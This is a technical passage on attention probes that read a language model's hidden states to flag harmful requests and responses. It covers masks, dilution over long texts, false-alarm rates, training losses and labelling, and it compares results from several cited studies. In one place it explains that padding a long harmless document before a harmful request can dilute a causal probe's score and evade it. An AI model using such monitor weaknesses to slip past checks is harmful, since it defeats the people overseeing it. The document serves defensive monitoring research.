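Every tenfold increase in length adds only about 2.3 points to the required gap, because attention weights grow exponentially with the scores. A mean probe, which has no gap, would give the passage a weight of 1% at 1,000 tokens and 0.001% at a million. But training a probe only on short texts does little to produce the larger gap that long texts require.

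Making q larger widens the gap between the attention scores of harmful and harmless tokens, but it also spreads out the harmless scores, and a long text gives harmless tokens many chances to score highly. If the harmless scores followed a bell curve, the harmful tokens would need scores at least 3.0 standard deviations above the harmless average to get half the weight at 1,000 tokens, and 4.8 at a million, even with the best possible scaling of q. Real attention scores may not follow a bell curve, so these figures are only a rough guide to how high the harmful tokens must score.

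Kramár and colleagues trained an attention probe on short texts, and it missed 88% of attacks in long ones. It flagged none of their long harmless texts, so "dilution" describes its problem much better than their term, "overtriggering". McKenzie and colleagues also found that placing high-stakes content in a benign context caused their probe to make errors. That fits dilution too, although the surrounding text could also have changed the hidden states of the high-stakes passage.

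A causal probe's score depends heavily on where the harmful passage appears. If the passage comes first, the score is high from the start, and a system that acts on the first alarm will catch it. If it comes after a long harmless text, the harmless tokens dilute its effect on the score. Suppose 1,000 harmless tokens come first and the harmful tokens have attention scores 2 points higher. With the values used in the table, the causal probe needs about 135 harmful tokens before its score reaches 1, while a probe with a ten-token window needs two. An attacker can easily exploit this weakness in a causal probe by pasting a long harmless document before the real request.

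### Repeated chances for a false alarm

A sliding window limits dilution, because the harmful passage shares attention with at most w − 1 other tokens. But the probe produces a new score at every token, and one false positive is enough to flag the whole text.

Suppose each window of a harmless text has a 0.01% chance of a false alarm, and the text has 2,000 windows. If the windows were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

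1 − (1 − 0.0001)^2000 ≈ 18%

For a million windows, the chance of at least one false alarm would be almost 100%. To keep it at 1% for 2,000 windows, the developer would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.0005% per window.

The windows aren't independent, though. Two neighbouring ten-token windows share nine tokens, so if one gives a false alarm, the next probably will too. If false alarms usually came in runs of five, the same 0.01% average would put only about 4% of texts over the threshold. Windows in the same text also tend to share a subject, so a computer security textbook may produce dozens of false alarms while a hundred cookery books produce none.

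The average false-alarm rate per window limits the share of 2,000-window texts with a false alarm to between 0.01% and 20%, however the windows depend on each other. The upper limit comes from the average number of false alarms per text, which is 0.2. This range is too wide to choose a threshold from, so the developer has to run the probe on complete harmless texts of realistic length and count how many it flags.

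The risk of false positives is greatest when a probe bases each judgement on very few tokens. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, a probe that used the highest token value from each head flagged 82% of long harmless texts.

A causal probe also gives repeated chances, but they become less frequent as the text goes on. By token 10,000, an ordinary new token has a weight of about 1 in 10,000 and barely moves the score. This makes the causal score more stable but also less sensitive to harm.

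### Fading out old tokens

A sliding window gives a token its full attention weight until it drops out, and then none. The position bias c·t in EleutherAI's probe reduces the weight gradually when c is positive. Relative to the newest token, a token's weight is multiplied by exp(−c) for every newer token, so it halves every ln(2)/c tokens. Alfano and colleagues list a probe from OpenAI as combining fixed-query attention with decay.

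To add decay to the streaming update, the probe multiplies the old Z by exp(−c) before adding each new token, or equivalently subtracts c from the log-normaliser. It still stores two numbers per head. With a half-life of one token, the scores in the five-token example are −1, −1, 2.63, 1.98 and 1.30. The last score is between the 1.67 from the causal mask and the 0.46 from the sliding-window mask.

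A more realistic half-life might be 100 tokens. If all attention scores are equal, the decayed weights of an endless text add up to those of only about 145 new tokens. Ten new harmful tokens then need attention scores about 2.6 above the rest to get half the total weight, however long the text is. Old evidence can still count if it was strong enough. After 1,000 tokens, a token keeps about one thousandth of its original weight, but an attention score 6.9 above the rest would make up for this decay. A hard window of similar length would have dropped the token.

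An exponential moving average is simpler still, because it drops the attention scores and uses only the token values:

EMA_t = α(v·h_t) + (1 − α)EMA_{t−1}

This has the same form as the streaming update, with a fixed α in place of β. In the attention probe, each token's content determines how far it moves the score, whereas the moving average gives every new token the same weight. Kramár and colleagues credit the method to earlier work at Anthropic and use α = 0.5, a starting value of 0 and the maximum over all positions. With these settings, the moving average after each of the five tokens is −0.50, −0.75, 1.13, 1.06 and 0.03. The latest four tokens have 94% of the weight, so the average has a very short memory and the score has many chances to cross the threshold.

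A smaller α gives a longer memory. Cunningham and colleagues train their linear probe with a plain average over 16 tokens but use an exponential moving average in deployment, because it stores one number instead of 16. An α of about 0.12 would match the average age of the tokens in a 16-token window.

Averaging is meant to prevent a single odd token from flagging an entire conversation. An attention-weighted window helps the probe find a short harmful phrase, but it protects less well against short misleading text. Suppose 15 tokens have a value of −1 and one has a value of 3. The plain average is −0.75, and the odd token would need a value of 31 to raise it to 1. But if the odd token also has an attention score 4 points above the others, an attention-weighted window gives it 78% of the weight and scores 2.14.

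### Combining a window with a memory

Some decisions need both close attention to recent text and some information about what came long before. Alfano and colleagues tested a self-attention probe that combines a window with a recurrent memory, a fixed-size list of numbers that the probe updates at each token. The update uses a minGRU, a small recurrent network, in which a learned gate controls how much of each number to replace:

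new memory = (1 − gate) × old memory + gate × new content

The gate has the same role as β in the streaming update, but each number in the memory has its own gate. This lets the probe keep one piece of information for a long time while it replaces another.

At token t, the window covers the latest W tokens, and the memory covers all earlier tokens, up to and including t − W. The probe compares the current token's query with the key of each token in the window and with a separate key made from the memory. A single softmax then divides the attention weight among the window tokens and the memory.

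The memory is one entry among W + 1. With equal attention scores and a window of 2,048 tokens, it would get less than 0.05% of the weight, although it may represent 100,000 tokens. Alfano and colleagues therefore add log W to the memory's attention score, which multiplies the score's exponential by W. If the scores are otherwise equal, the memory and the window as a whole then each get half the weight. A learned bias lets training adjust that balance.

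This arrangement keeps storage and computation per token constant, but it can't compare a new token with individual old tokens. If the gate didn't keep the neighbour's working hours when they left the window, the probe can't recover them at the later question about the lock, unless the language model has carried them forward in its hidden states.

### Letting the text set the boundaries

A fixed window can cut a harmful instruction in half or combine the end of one topic with the start of the next. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) avoid fixed lengths when detecting false statements by language models. Their localisation probe predicts whether each token belongs to the same factual claim as the token before. A classification probe then uses the hidden states across the whole claim to estimate whether it is false. Both probes use attention, and the researchers found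 the two-step approach critical for reliable detection.

A harm probe could use the same approach, with passages of harmful help in place of factual claims. It would make one judgement per passage instead of one per token, so it would have fewer chances to raise a false alarm. But it could only score a passage once it ended, so it would suit reviewing finished text better than stopping a model partway through. Any mistake in finding a passage's boundaries could also affect its classification.

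### Matching the mask to the decision

| Decision | Mask and score | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Is this short, finished prompt harmful as a whole? | Whole text, or the final causal score, which is identical for a fixed-query probe | A misleading token takes most of the weight |
| Does this long document contain a harmful passage? | Sliding window, rolling maximum | Repeated chances for a false alarm |
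| Is the conversation so far likely to end in harm? | Causal, latest score | Dilution when the warning signs come late |
| Has the model just begun to give harmful help? | Sliding window or decay, latest score | The explanation that makes a passage harmless is outside the window |
| Has the model returned to harmless behaviour after an alarm? | Sliding window or decay, latest score but never the rolling maximum | Newer hidden states still contain information about the harmful request |
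| Do distant messages in a live conversation add up to harm? | Causal self-attention, or a window with a memory | High cost without a window, lost details with one |
| Do distant messages in a finished conversation add up to harm? | Whole-text self-attention | Cost grows with the square of the length |

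## Labelling the data and training the probe

The mask and the labels both depend on what the developer wants the probe to do. Judging a finished exchange takes one label per exchange. To stop a model when it begins to give harmful help, and let it carry on once it refuses, the developer needs labels that show which passages are harmful. Passage labels cost much more, and several of the training methods below are attempts to do without them.

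### Collecting the texts

The training set needs harmful texts, ordinary traffic and hard negatives, which are harmless texts that closely resemble harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts curate and label the short attack prompts and short hard negatives. The hard negatives include questions about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked and requests to check code for vulnerabilities. Without hard negatives, nearly every training text about hacking would be an attack, so a probe could fit the data well by detecting only the topic.

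A developer can also generate the texts in pairs. For their chemical weapons data, He et al. had a language model split a written policy into single rules, then combined each rule with a persona and a situation. They used each combination to generate one harmful query and one legitimate question on a related subject.

Alfano and colleagues ran an automated attacker with harmful goals against a model. Because the model could refuse, a harmful goal didn't guarantee a harmful conversation, so a language-model judge labelled each conversation by its content. Cunningham and colleagues used soft labels (probabilities instead of zeros and ones) from a large fine-tuned classifier, but hard labels from their synthetic data worked about as well.

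Dataset sizes vary widely. The high-stakes training set that He and colleagues reused from McKenzie and colleagues has 9,908 examples. Alfano and colleagues used 52,387 conversations with 1,041,072 labelled passages, 22% of them harmful, and their recurrent probe was still improving when trained on the full set. Cunningham and colleagues found that their linear probe did not improve when trained on more than about a quarter of their exchanges. A linear probe has fewer ways to use extra examples, which may explain the difference. In Alfano and colleagues' tests, the recurrent probe and a simpler MLP probe did about equally well with 10,000 labelled passages, and the recurrent probe was clearly better at locating harm only when trained on more data.

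The source of the training texts can matter more than their number. Alfano and colleagues trained their fixed-query probe on two sets of roughly 320,000 passages each. One came entirely from the automated attacks, and the other also included real deployment data and texts from vendors. Training on the mixed set raised the partial AUROC from 0.625 to 0.713 on held-out deployment and vendor conversations, but lowered it from 0.854 to 0.814 on held-out automated attacks. That is a good trade for most developers, because the probe has to work on real traffic.

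### Choosing the layer and the site

Most of the probes described so far read the residual stream at a single layer. Alfano and colleagues tried the inputs to layers 23, 26 and 30 of their model. On validation data, layer 26 worked best for the fixed-query probe and layer 30 for the MLP probe, so the best layer depends on the probe as well as the model.

Cunningham and colleagues avoided choosing a layer by joining the vectors from all layers into one long vector. With all layers, about 1.4% of the attacks in their test data succeeded, and every smaller selection of layers they tested did worse. A single-head attention probe on all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B would still be small, with 262,145 parameters instead of 8,193. Storing the training data is harder, because at two bytes per number, the vectors for 10,000 exchanges of 3,000 tokens take up about 250 gigabytes for one layer and 8 terabytes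 for all 32.

Within each layer, the developer can also read the output of the attention part or the MLP part before the model adds it to the residual stream. He et al. compared all three sites using log-space AUROC, the area under the curve of recall against the false-positive rate, with the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%. On this scale, the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. On chemical weapons data, probes on MLP outputs scored higher than probes on the residual stream by 12 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 6.6 on Qwen3-8B and 10.9 on Gemma-2-9B.

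Results on the biological data were weaker and less consistent. Attention outputs were best on Llama and Gemma, by 1.5 and 2.4 points over the residual stream, and MLP outputs were best on Qwen, by 3.6 points. On Llama, MLP outputs scored 3.5 points below attention outputs and about 2 points below the residual stream. Attention or MLP outputs therefore do consistently better, as the study's summary claims, only if the developer picks the right one for each model and subject.

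It is also unclear how far the result applies to a probe that reads one layer, because He and colleagues joined the vectors from all layers, as Cunningham and colleagues did. A single-layer probe could lose a lot of information by switching from the residual stream, which contains everything that earlier layers added, to an attention or MLP output, which contains only what that layer adds. The comparison covers three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and two kinds of weapons, so the other sites are worth trying but may not be better.

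### One label, many scores

An exchange label covers a whole conversation, but a live probe gives a score at every token. If a developer labelled every token in the phishing conversation "harmful", they would train the probe to flag the model's initial refusal and the friendly opening line of the email.

Cunningham and colleagues explain the problem using two exchanges that start with the same harmless text. One then turns harmful and the other doesn't. Their hidden states are identical over the shared beginning, so the probe has to give both the same scores there, although one label is 1 and the other is 0. The usual loss for this kind of training is binary cross-entropy:

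BCE(y, p) = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

Here y is the label and p is the probe's output after the sigmoid. Averaged over the two exchanges, the loss on their shared beginning is lowest at p = 0.5. With more exchanges that begin this way, the loss is lowest when p equals the fraction that end in harm. This loss therefore suits a probe meant to forecast harm, but not one meant to judge the text so far.

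### Training on the pooled score

The simplest solution for an attention probe is to apply the loss only to the score for the whole text:

L = BCE(y, σ(s))

Kramár and colleagues train their probes with one label for each text. This is enough because the softmax average combines the token values into one score. Harmless tokens in a harmful text can keep low values as long as they get little weight.

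It may seem surprising that q can learn where to look when no label says where the harm is. Each training step changes q in the direction

(y − p) × sum of a_t (v·h_t − A) h_t

where A is the weighted average of the token values. In a harmful text, y − p is positive, so the step moves q towards the hidden states of tokens with above-average values and away from the rest. In a harmless text it does the opposite.

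In the earlier five-token example, suppose q starts at zero, so every weight is 0.2 and A is 0.2. In the sum, the hidden state of token 3 is multiplied by 0.56, that of token 4 by 0.16, and each of the other three by −0.24, so if the text is harmful, q moves mostly towards token 3. In a text of 4,000 tokens, each token's starting weight would be 1/4,000, so a short harmful passage would have very little influence on the first training steps. This is one reason attention probes are easier to train on short texts.

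The pooled loss directly trains only the final score, not the intermediate scores that a causal or sliding-window mask produces. Changing the scoring rule after training can increase error. When Kramár and colleagues trained a probe with softmax weights and then scored texts using each head's highest token value, its weighted test error was 21.93%, compared with 5.35% when they trained with the maximum from the start. The same change did not hurt their windowed attention probe, which had an error of 2.64% with its usual rule and 2.50% with the maximum. A developer who plans to deploy a probe with a different mask should at least test it with that mask, and preferably train with it.

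### Giving the highest scores the most weight

Cunningham and colleagues train the scores at every position, but apply the exchange label mainly where the probe already suspects harm. They first smooth the token scores z_t with the 16-token average mentioned earlier:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15})/16

They then weight the loss at each position by a softmax over these smoothed scores:

w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / (sum of exp(z̄_j/τ) over all positions j)

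L = sum of w_t × BCE(y, σ(z̄_t))

The temperature τ is 1, and positions without a full window of 16 tokens don't count unless the whole text is shorter than 16 tokens. The weights apply to the losses during training, and the deployed probe doesn't use them, so they aren't attention weights despite the similar formula. Cunningham and colleagues' probe is linear, but the same loss works for an attention probe if its causal or windowed scores replace z_t.

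Suppose a text's four smoothed scores are −2, −2, −2 and 2. The loss depends on the label and on how the developer combines the positions.

| Loss | Text labelled harmful | Text labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the losses at all positions | 1.63 | 0.63 |
| Loss on the average score | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| Softmax-weighted loss, τ = 1 | 0.23 | 2.02 |
| Loss on the highest score | 0.13 | 2.13 |

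If the text is harmful, one high score is the right result, because the other three positions may well be harmless. The softmax-weighted loss is therefore low, while the plain average penalises the probe heavily for the three low scores. If the text is harmless, the high score is a false alarm that would interrupt the user, and the softmax-weighted loss is more than three times the plain average. Weighting positions by the absolute size of the score wouldn't work, because confident and correct low scores at the start of a harmful exchange would count against the probe.

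Because the weights depend on the scores, training could slightly reduce the loss on the harmless text by raising the three low scores, which would take weight away from the high one. Alfano and colleagues prevent this by treating the weights as constants when they calculate each training step.

Cunningham and colleagues tested smoothing and weighting on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break their defences. They set thresholds so that each probe would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot use. Each change reduced the number of attacks the probe let through, and using both reduced it most.

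### Requiring several windows to agree

A softmax-weighted loss still concentrates on the highest scores, and He and colleagues argue that this teaches probes to rely on a few alarming words. A biologist's conversation can contain plenty of those. Their method keeps the 16-token averages but applies the loss to the average of the K highest ones:

z_text = average of the K highest values of z̄_t

L_K = BCE(y, σ(z_text))

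With K = 2, the high score no longer determines z_text by itself, and the four scores in the example give a z_text of 0 and a loss of 0.69 under either label.

For harmless texts only, they add a penalty for uneven scores. Each position gets a weight p_t = σ(z̄_t/τ_s), so high scores count more. The penalty is the weighted variance:

μ = (sum of p_t z̄_t) / (sum of p_t)

V = (sum of p_t (z̄_t − μ)²) / (sum of p_t)

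L = L_K + λ(1 − y)V

The default settings are K = 8, λ = 0.01 and τ_s = 2. In the example, V is 3.99, which adds 0.04 to the loss if the text is harmless. A text with a score of −2 everywhere would have no penalty. Harmful texts are exempt because a request and its answer can be far apart, with harmless text between them. Applying the penalty to harmful texts as well made results worse in the chemical tests.

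The 35.55% gain in recall at a 1% false-positive rate, mentioned earlier, was measured on biological data against the softmax-weighted loss. The figure is probably in percentage points, since the 16.80% gain in log-space AUROC reported with it is the difference between 82.15 and 65.35. Most of the AUROC gain came from using the K highest windows, which alone raised the score to 78.83, and the penalty added the remaining 3.3 points.

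The results elsewhere are less impressive. On the chemical data with Llama, log-space AUROC rose from 78.93 to 81.68, but the new method's standard deviation across runs was about 2.6 points. On the general high-stakes data, the average gain over the softmax-weighted loss was at most 1.1 points on every model, and an ordinary attention probe did better on several of the test sets. He and colleagues suggest that those texts, at around 300 tokens, are too short for the method to help much. The method therefore looks most useful for long exchanges full of technical vocabulary.

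The explanation for the gain is also incomplete. Neighbouring 16-token windows share 15 tokens, so a single token can raise the score of all eight of the highest windows. If one token scores 31 and every other token in the text scores −1, all 16 windows containing the high-scoring token average 1, and so do the top eight. The loss doesn't strictly require separate pieces of evidence unless K is above 16, yet raising K from 8 to 16 made the probe worse. The penalty discourages such spikes in harmless training texts, but it contributed the smaller part of the gain.

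### Labelling each passage

All of these losses train the probe without labels showing where the harm is. Alfano and colleagues added such labels. A language model divided each conversation into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. The judge then worked through a fixed series of policy questions about each chunk, using the conversation up to that point, and labelled the chunk only if every plausible set of answers led to the same verdict. In the test data, this left fewer than 0.1% of the requests and responses without a label. Unlabelled chunks stay in the training text as context but have no loss of their own.

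A chunk can contain both a harmful command and the reasoning that led to it. If only the command were labelled harmful, training would penalise the probe for flagging harm during the reasoning, when there was still time to act.

The chunk-maximum loss applies each label to the highest score in its chunk:

L_c = BCE(y_c, σ(highest s_t in chunk c))

Using only the highest-scoring token's loss in each chunk rewards at least one high score in a harmful chunk and penalises the highest score in a harmless one. The softmax-weighted loss approaches this as the temperature approaches zero. Alfano and colleagues used the softmax version within each chunk, with a temperature of 0.1 for their final probe, which is low enough to approximate using the maximum. They also gave harmful and harmless chunks equal total weight, which helps training but means the probe's output isn't the real probability of harm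 in ordinary traffic.

The study trained matched pairs of probes to test whether chunk labels are worth collecting. Both probes in a pair had the same design, starting values and learning rate, but one used chunk labels and the other used a single label for each whole session (an exchange label in the sense used above). The results are rescaled partial AUROCs up to a 10% false-positive rate.

| Learning rate | Training labels | Harmful requests | Harmful responses | Whole sessions |
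|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | Chunk | 0.900 | 0.863 | 0.947 |
| 0.0003 | Exchange | 0.641 | 0.614 | 0.958 |
| 0.001 | Chunk | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.943 |
| 0.001 | Exchange | 0.654 | 0.624 | 0.960 |
| 0.003 | Chunk | 0.889 | 0.843 | 0.939 |
| 0.003 | Exchange | 0.596 | 0.624 | 0.950 |

Probes trained on exchange labels were poor at locating harm but slightly better at ranking whole sessions than probes trained on chunk labels. The loss explains both results. In a harmful session, the exchange-label loss never penalises a high score, even on a harmless passage, so it doesn't train the probe to lower its score after a refusal. But it directly trains the ranking of whole sessions, which chunk labels train only indirectly.

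These probes were recurrent, so the sizes of the differences may not carry over to an attention probe. Their direction very probably will, because the missing penalty comes from the labels, not the probe's design. The comparison also somewhat favours chunk labels, since the same judge labelled the training and test chunks and a probe can learn that judge's labelling patterns. This is unlikely to explain a gap of a quarter of a point on this scale.

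Chunk labels don't solve the problem completely. At the threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless sessions, Alfano and colleagues' final probe flagged 0.80% of chunks in wholly harmless sessions, but 21.0% of the chunks labelled harmless in harmful sessions. When the researchers read some of these flagged chunks, many appeared to contain harm that the judge had missed. The rest are real errors, of the kind that would interrupt a model while it was refusing.

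Exchange labels are cheaper than chunk labels and at least as good for reviewing finished conversations. Chunk labels are worth the extra cost if a developer wants to act on the score at a particular moment.

### Settings for training

The language model stays frozen, so the developer can compute the hidden states once and reuse them throughout training. This is inconvenient when the texts are very long. Kramár and colleagues found that training on prompts of up to a million tokens cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, mostly because the hidden states did not fit in the processors' memory.

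EleutherAI's attention probes start training as mean probes, with q at zero. Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, keeps q close to zero unless unequal weights fit the data substantially better. EleutherAI chose the amount of decay from 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, using five-fold cross-validation on the 80% of the data reserved for training.

Most of these studies use AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, but the details differ widely.

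| Study | Optimiser | Length of training | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | AdamW | 500 steps | Weight decay from 0 to 0.1 |
| Kramár and colleagues | AdamW, all data in every step | 1,000 epochs | Best of 100 seeds |
| He and colleagues | AdamW, 128 texts per step | Up to 10 or 20 epochs | Learning rate 0.00005, early stopping |
| Alfano and colleagues | AdamC, a variant of AdamW | 4 epochs | Weight decay 0.01, learning rate 0.001 for the fixed-query probe |

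An epoch is one pass through the training data. Kramár and colleagues trained for a thousand epochs and saw little or no overfitting on their validation data. But Alfano and colleagues found that extra epochs could make the probe worse on new texts when the training set was small, so it's safer to save several versions during training and keep the one that does best on validation data.

Alfano and colleagues' settings are the most directly relevant to a single-head attention probe, because they come from a search on that design alone, which covered 108 combinations of layer, smoothing, learning rate, schedule and loss temperature. The best version read layer 26, used no smoothing and had a loss temperature of 0.1, with a learning rate that fell gradually after its peak. The best learning rate will depend on the size of the hidden states, so 0.001 is a starting point for other developers.

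The choice of optimiser can also distort comparisons between probes. EleutherAI trained its mean and last-token probes for 2,000 steps with L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss. Its mean probes did better with L-BFGS than with AdamW, so a study that trained every probe with AdamW could make attention probes look more useful than they are.

### Choosing among seeds

A seed sets the probe's random starting values. For a mean-pooled linear probe, the loss has no separate local minima, so any seed should lead to much the same result if training runs long enough. An attention probe learns q and v together, and the best value of each depends on the other, so probes trained from different seeds can attend to different tokens and reach different scores.

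Kramár and colleagues trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation error. Compared with the median seed, this reduced the weighted test error by 0.008 on average across designs, although the median reduction was 0.003. Switching from the mean-pooled linear probe to the best design reduced the error far more, from 0.064 to 0.025, which is about five times the average gain from choosing a seed and 13 times the median gain. A developer with limited time would therefore do better to try a handful of seeds for several designs before trying a hundred for one.

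Picking the best of many seeds also makes the validation result look too good. Suppose 100 probes all have a true recall of 80% and the validation set has 100 harmful texts. The standard error of each probe's measured recall is 4 percentage points, so if the probes' errors were independent, the highest-scoring probe would appear to have a recall of about 90%. The probes' errors overlap because they are tested on the same texts, so the inflation is smaller, but the developer still needs a separate test set that wasn't used to choose the probe. Related conversations should all go into the same set, as they do in Alfano and colleagues' data, or the test set may contain near-copies of the training texts.

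Kramár and colleagues went further, taking the ordinary traffic for training from one Google product and that for validation and testing from another, with coding prompts only in the test set. This gives a more realistic estimate of how the probe will perform on unfamiliar traffic, but it makes the choice of seed less reliable. The seed that did best on the test data often did much better there than the one they had chosen. Unlike the test data, the validation data contained no hard negatives or multi-turn attacks, so the selection couldn't favour seeds that handled them well. Adding a few hundred such texts to the validation set might well have improved the choice more than training another hundred seeds.

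## Comparing the attention probe with linear, MLP and recurrent probes

Studies disagree on whether attention probes are better than simpler probes, partly because some teams trained the simpler probes better than others did. In an appendix, Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on public datasets. Their attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.98, and their linear probe had 0.81. A logistic regression from earlier work, which is also a linear probe, had 0.95 on the same datasets and language model. The advantage of attention is therefore 0.17 over their own linear probe but only 0.03 over the earlier one.

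### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Ideally, the probes in a comparison differ only in architecture, and the researcher trains them all on the same texts with the same kind of label, puts equal effort into tuning each one, and repeats the training with several seeds.

The type of label can matter more than the architecture. Switching from chunk labels to exchange labels lowered a recurrent probe's partial AUROC by about 0.25, while the best and worst of the six architectures that Alfano and colleagues compared differed by only 0.10.

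Using the same layer for every probe may favour the design used to pick that layer. McKenzie and colleagues picked a layer with an early probe design and then used that layer for all the other designs. Alfano and colleagues avoided this by choosing the layer separately for each architecture, with the same number of settings each time.

Tuning probes equally well can require different settings for each. Kramár and colleagues attribute their linear probe's low score to learning rates and other settings they had chosen for probes at least 10 to 100 times larger. It's better to train each probe until its validation score stops improving, and to report the score from a typical seed instead of the best one.

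In *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), the Sing Team at Ant Group rebuilt two other companies' harm detectors with the same architecture and training data, so that only the training method differed. The comparisons of probe architectures below are not quite as well controlled.

### One head against mean and last-token probes

EleutherAI compared these probes on hidden states from two small models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. On 11 datasets covering jailbreaks, banking questions, news and other subjects, mean probes generally beat last-token probes, and the single-head attention probe beat the mean probe on some datasets and lost on others. The results were still mixed when the mean probe used AdamW, the optimiser that suits it less well. On the Neurons In A Haystack datasets, last-token probes and single-head attention probes both generally beat mean probes.

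EleutherAI concludes that attention probes are mostly comparable to whichever simple probe suits the dataset. That helps a developer who doesn't know in advance which simple probe will work better, but training both simple probes and comparing them on validation data takes little extra work. Most of the datasets are unrelated to harm, and EleutherAI doesn't mention repeating runs with different seeds, so small differences on individual datasets don't mean much.

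McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes conversations are closer to the task of detecting harmful content. They trained six kinds of probe on the same synthetic conversations, with three seeds each, and tested them on six datasets from other sources, including medical records and prompts written to provoke harmful answers. The attention probe had the highest mean AUROC on the development datasets, at over 0.95. The softmax and mean probes scored slightly lower, but the softmax probe slightly outperformed the attention probe on the test datasets.

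The softmax probe did as well as the attention probe without a separate q, so these results only weakly support including one. The mean probe did best of the three when training data was scarce, because the other two needed a minimum number of examples to reach their best scores.

The last-token probe consistently performed poorly. The two probes that take a maximum, one over single tokens and one over 40-token windows, did relatively well on a set of medical dialogues but worse elsewhere. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a few specific words may be enough to classify those dialogues, while classifying most high-stakes conversations requires the whole context.

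Two choices make these results less certain. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test conversations, and the researchers discarded those it scored as ambiguous, so the datasets contain few borderline cases. They also used the development datasets to choose attention as their best probe, so its lead on those datasets may partly be luck.

### A direct test on harmful responses

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, tested how well a plain single-head attention probe detects harm itself. The probe has the 2d + 1 parameters described earlier, with no MLP or position bias. They trained all four probes on layer 48 of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using 20,000 labelled prompts and responses, half of them harmful. They then tested the probes on the same model's responses to two kinds of jailbreak.

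The rolling probe in this study gives each token a linear score, averages the scores over 16-token windows and takes the highest average, with no learned attention. The study also includes two text monitors: a 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers fine-tuned on the same data, and Qwen3Guard's 4-billion-parameter streaming model, which they used as released.

| Monitor | AUROC, finished responses | Recall while the response is being written | False-positive rate while the response is being written | Median position of first alarm |
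|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 90.8% | 8.1% | 29% of the way through |
| Last-token probe | 0.972 | 61.8% | 14.5% | 26% |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 91.3% | 1.7% | 14% |
| Attention probe | 0.965 | 82.4% | 4.7% | 15% |
| Fine-tuned text monitor | 0.995 | 57.5% | 16.3% | 16% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 94.8% | 5.8% | 3% |

On finished responses, the attention probe came last. Its AUROC was only 0.017 below the mean probe's, but at a fixed threshold it caught 85.5% of harmful responses, compared with 89.6% for the mean probe. Each probe's threshold was meant to flag 1% of safe responses, but both probes flagged 3.9%.

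The probes were trained very differently, though. The mean and last-token probes trained for 200 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01, and the researchers kept the version that did best on validation data. The attention probe trained for one epoch at a learning rate of 0.001. In one of Alfano and colleagues' experiments, a fixed-query probe performed best after six epochs, and Kramár and colleagues trained theirs for a thousand. The attention probe here may have stopped training too early, so the comparison is poor evidence that averaging is better than attention.

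The comparison with the rolling probe is much fairer, because both trained for one epoch with the same learning rate and weight decay. While responses were still being written, the rolling probe caught about 316 of the 346 harmful ones and the attention probe about 285. The rolling probe also raised fewer false alarms, three compared with eight on 172 safe responses, and lowering the attention probe's threshold to catch more harm would only have widened that gap. The difference in recall is more reliable than the difference in false alarms, which is only five responses and depends on thresholds the researchers set using only 28 safe responses.

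Guan and colleagues repeated the test on responses from two smaller models, using the same 32-billion-parameter model to compute the hidden states. The attention probe had a higher AUROC than the mean probe on responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B (0.935 against 0.844), but a lower one on responses from a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model (0.722 against 0.784). The rolling probe had the highest AUROC of the three on both sets, at 0.962 and 0.887.

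Whether the mean probe or the attention probe does better therefore depends on the texts, but the rolling probe beat the attention probe on all three sources. A short window seems to have helped more than a learned query. The study doesn't test the two together, so it doesn't show whether an attention-weighted window would have done better still.

### More heads and a larger probe

Attention probes do better with more than one head. On EleutherAI's first group of datasets, eight-head probes mostly beat the best-trained mean probes and always beat mean probes trained with AdamW. Going from one head to two helped about as much as going from two to eight, so if one head isn't enough, a developer can try a second before anything more elaborate.

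Kramár and colleagues got 0.98 with a probe that has an MLP followed by ten attention heads, so the result isn't evidence for a single-head probe. They used the Gemma-2 9B base model, 12 public datasets and 100 seeds for each combination of probe and dataset. Attention scores about 0.03 higher than logistic regression both in their table of medians (0.983 and 0.951) and in their text (0.975 and 0.944).

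Much of the attention probe's advantage is on a few datasets. On a test of commonsense morality, it had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.83 for logistic regression. On deontology, another test of moral judgement, the scores were 0.99 and 0.95. Both scored 0.98 on political news. On technology and entertainment news, the linear probe scored 0.97, only 0.01 below the attention probe.

That linear probe did badly mainly on the ethics datasets. On virtue ethics it scored 0.67, while logistic regression scored 0.99. Unsuitable training settings may not be the only reason, since the two baselines may also use different tokens. Kramár and colleagues' linear probe averages over all the tokens, while the logistic regression results come from Kantamneni and colleagues, who probed the last token.

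The attention probe scored 0.94 on commonsense morality, compared with 0.86 in Kantamneni and colleagues' earlier results. Kramár and colleagues suggest that the MLP may explain the difference, but they didn't test their probe on these datasets without it. Two designs found by an automated search scored almost exactly the same as the attention probe, so even a better architecture would probably show little advantage on these datasets.

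*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) compares three ways of combining tokens on two datasets of harmful prompts. Its probes read every layer of the language model. Each probe combines the tokens within each layer into one vector, combines the layers' vectors in the same way, and then applies a linear classifier.

- Direct pooling takes the mean or the maximum of the vectors.
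- Scoring attention takes a weighted average with one learned query per layer, so its token step is close to a single-head attention probe.
- Multi-head self-attention compares the tokens with each other before pooling them.

The scores below are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 100. A probe's F1 is high only if it catches most harmful prompts and most of the prompts it flags are harmful.

| Test | Pooling | Scoring attention | Multi-head self-attention |
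|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, Llama-3.2-3B | 73.5 | 80.5 | 84.5 |
| ToxicChat, GPT-OSS-20B | 77.4 | 79.2 | 86.2 |
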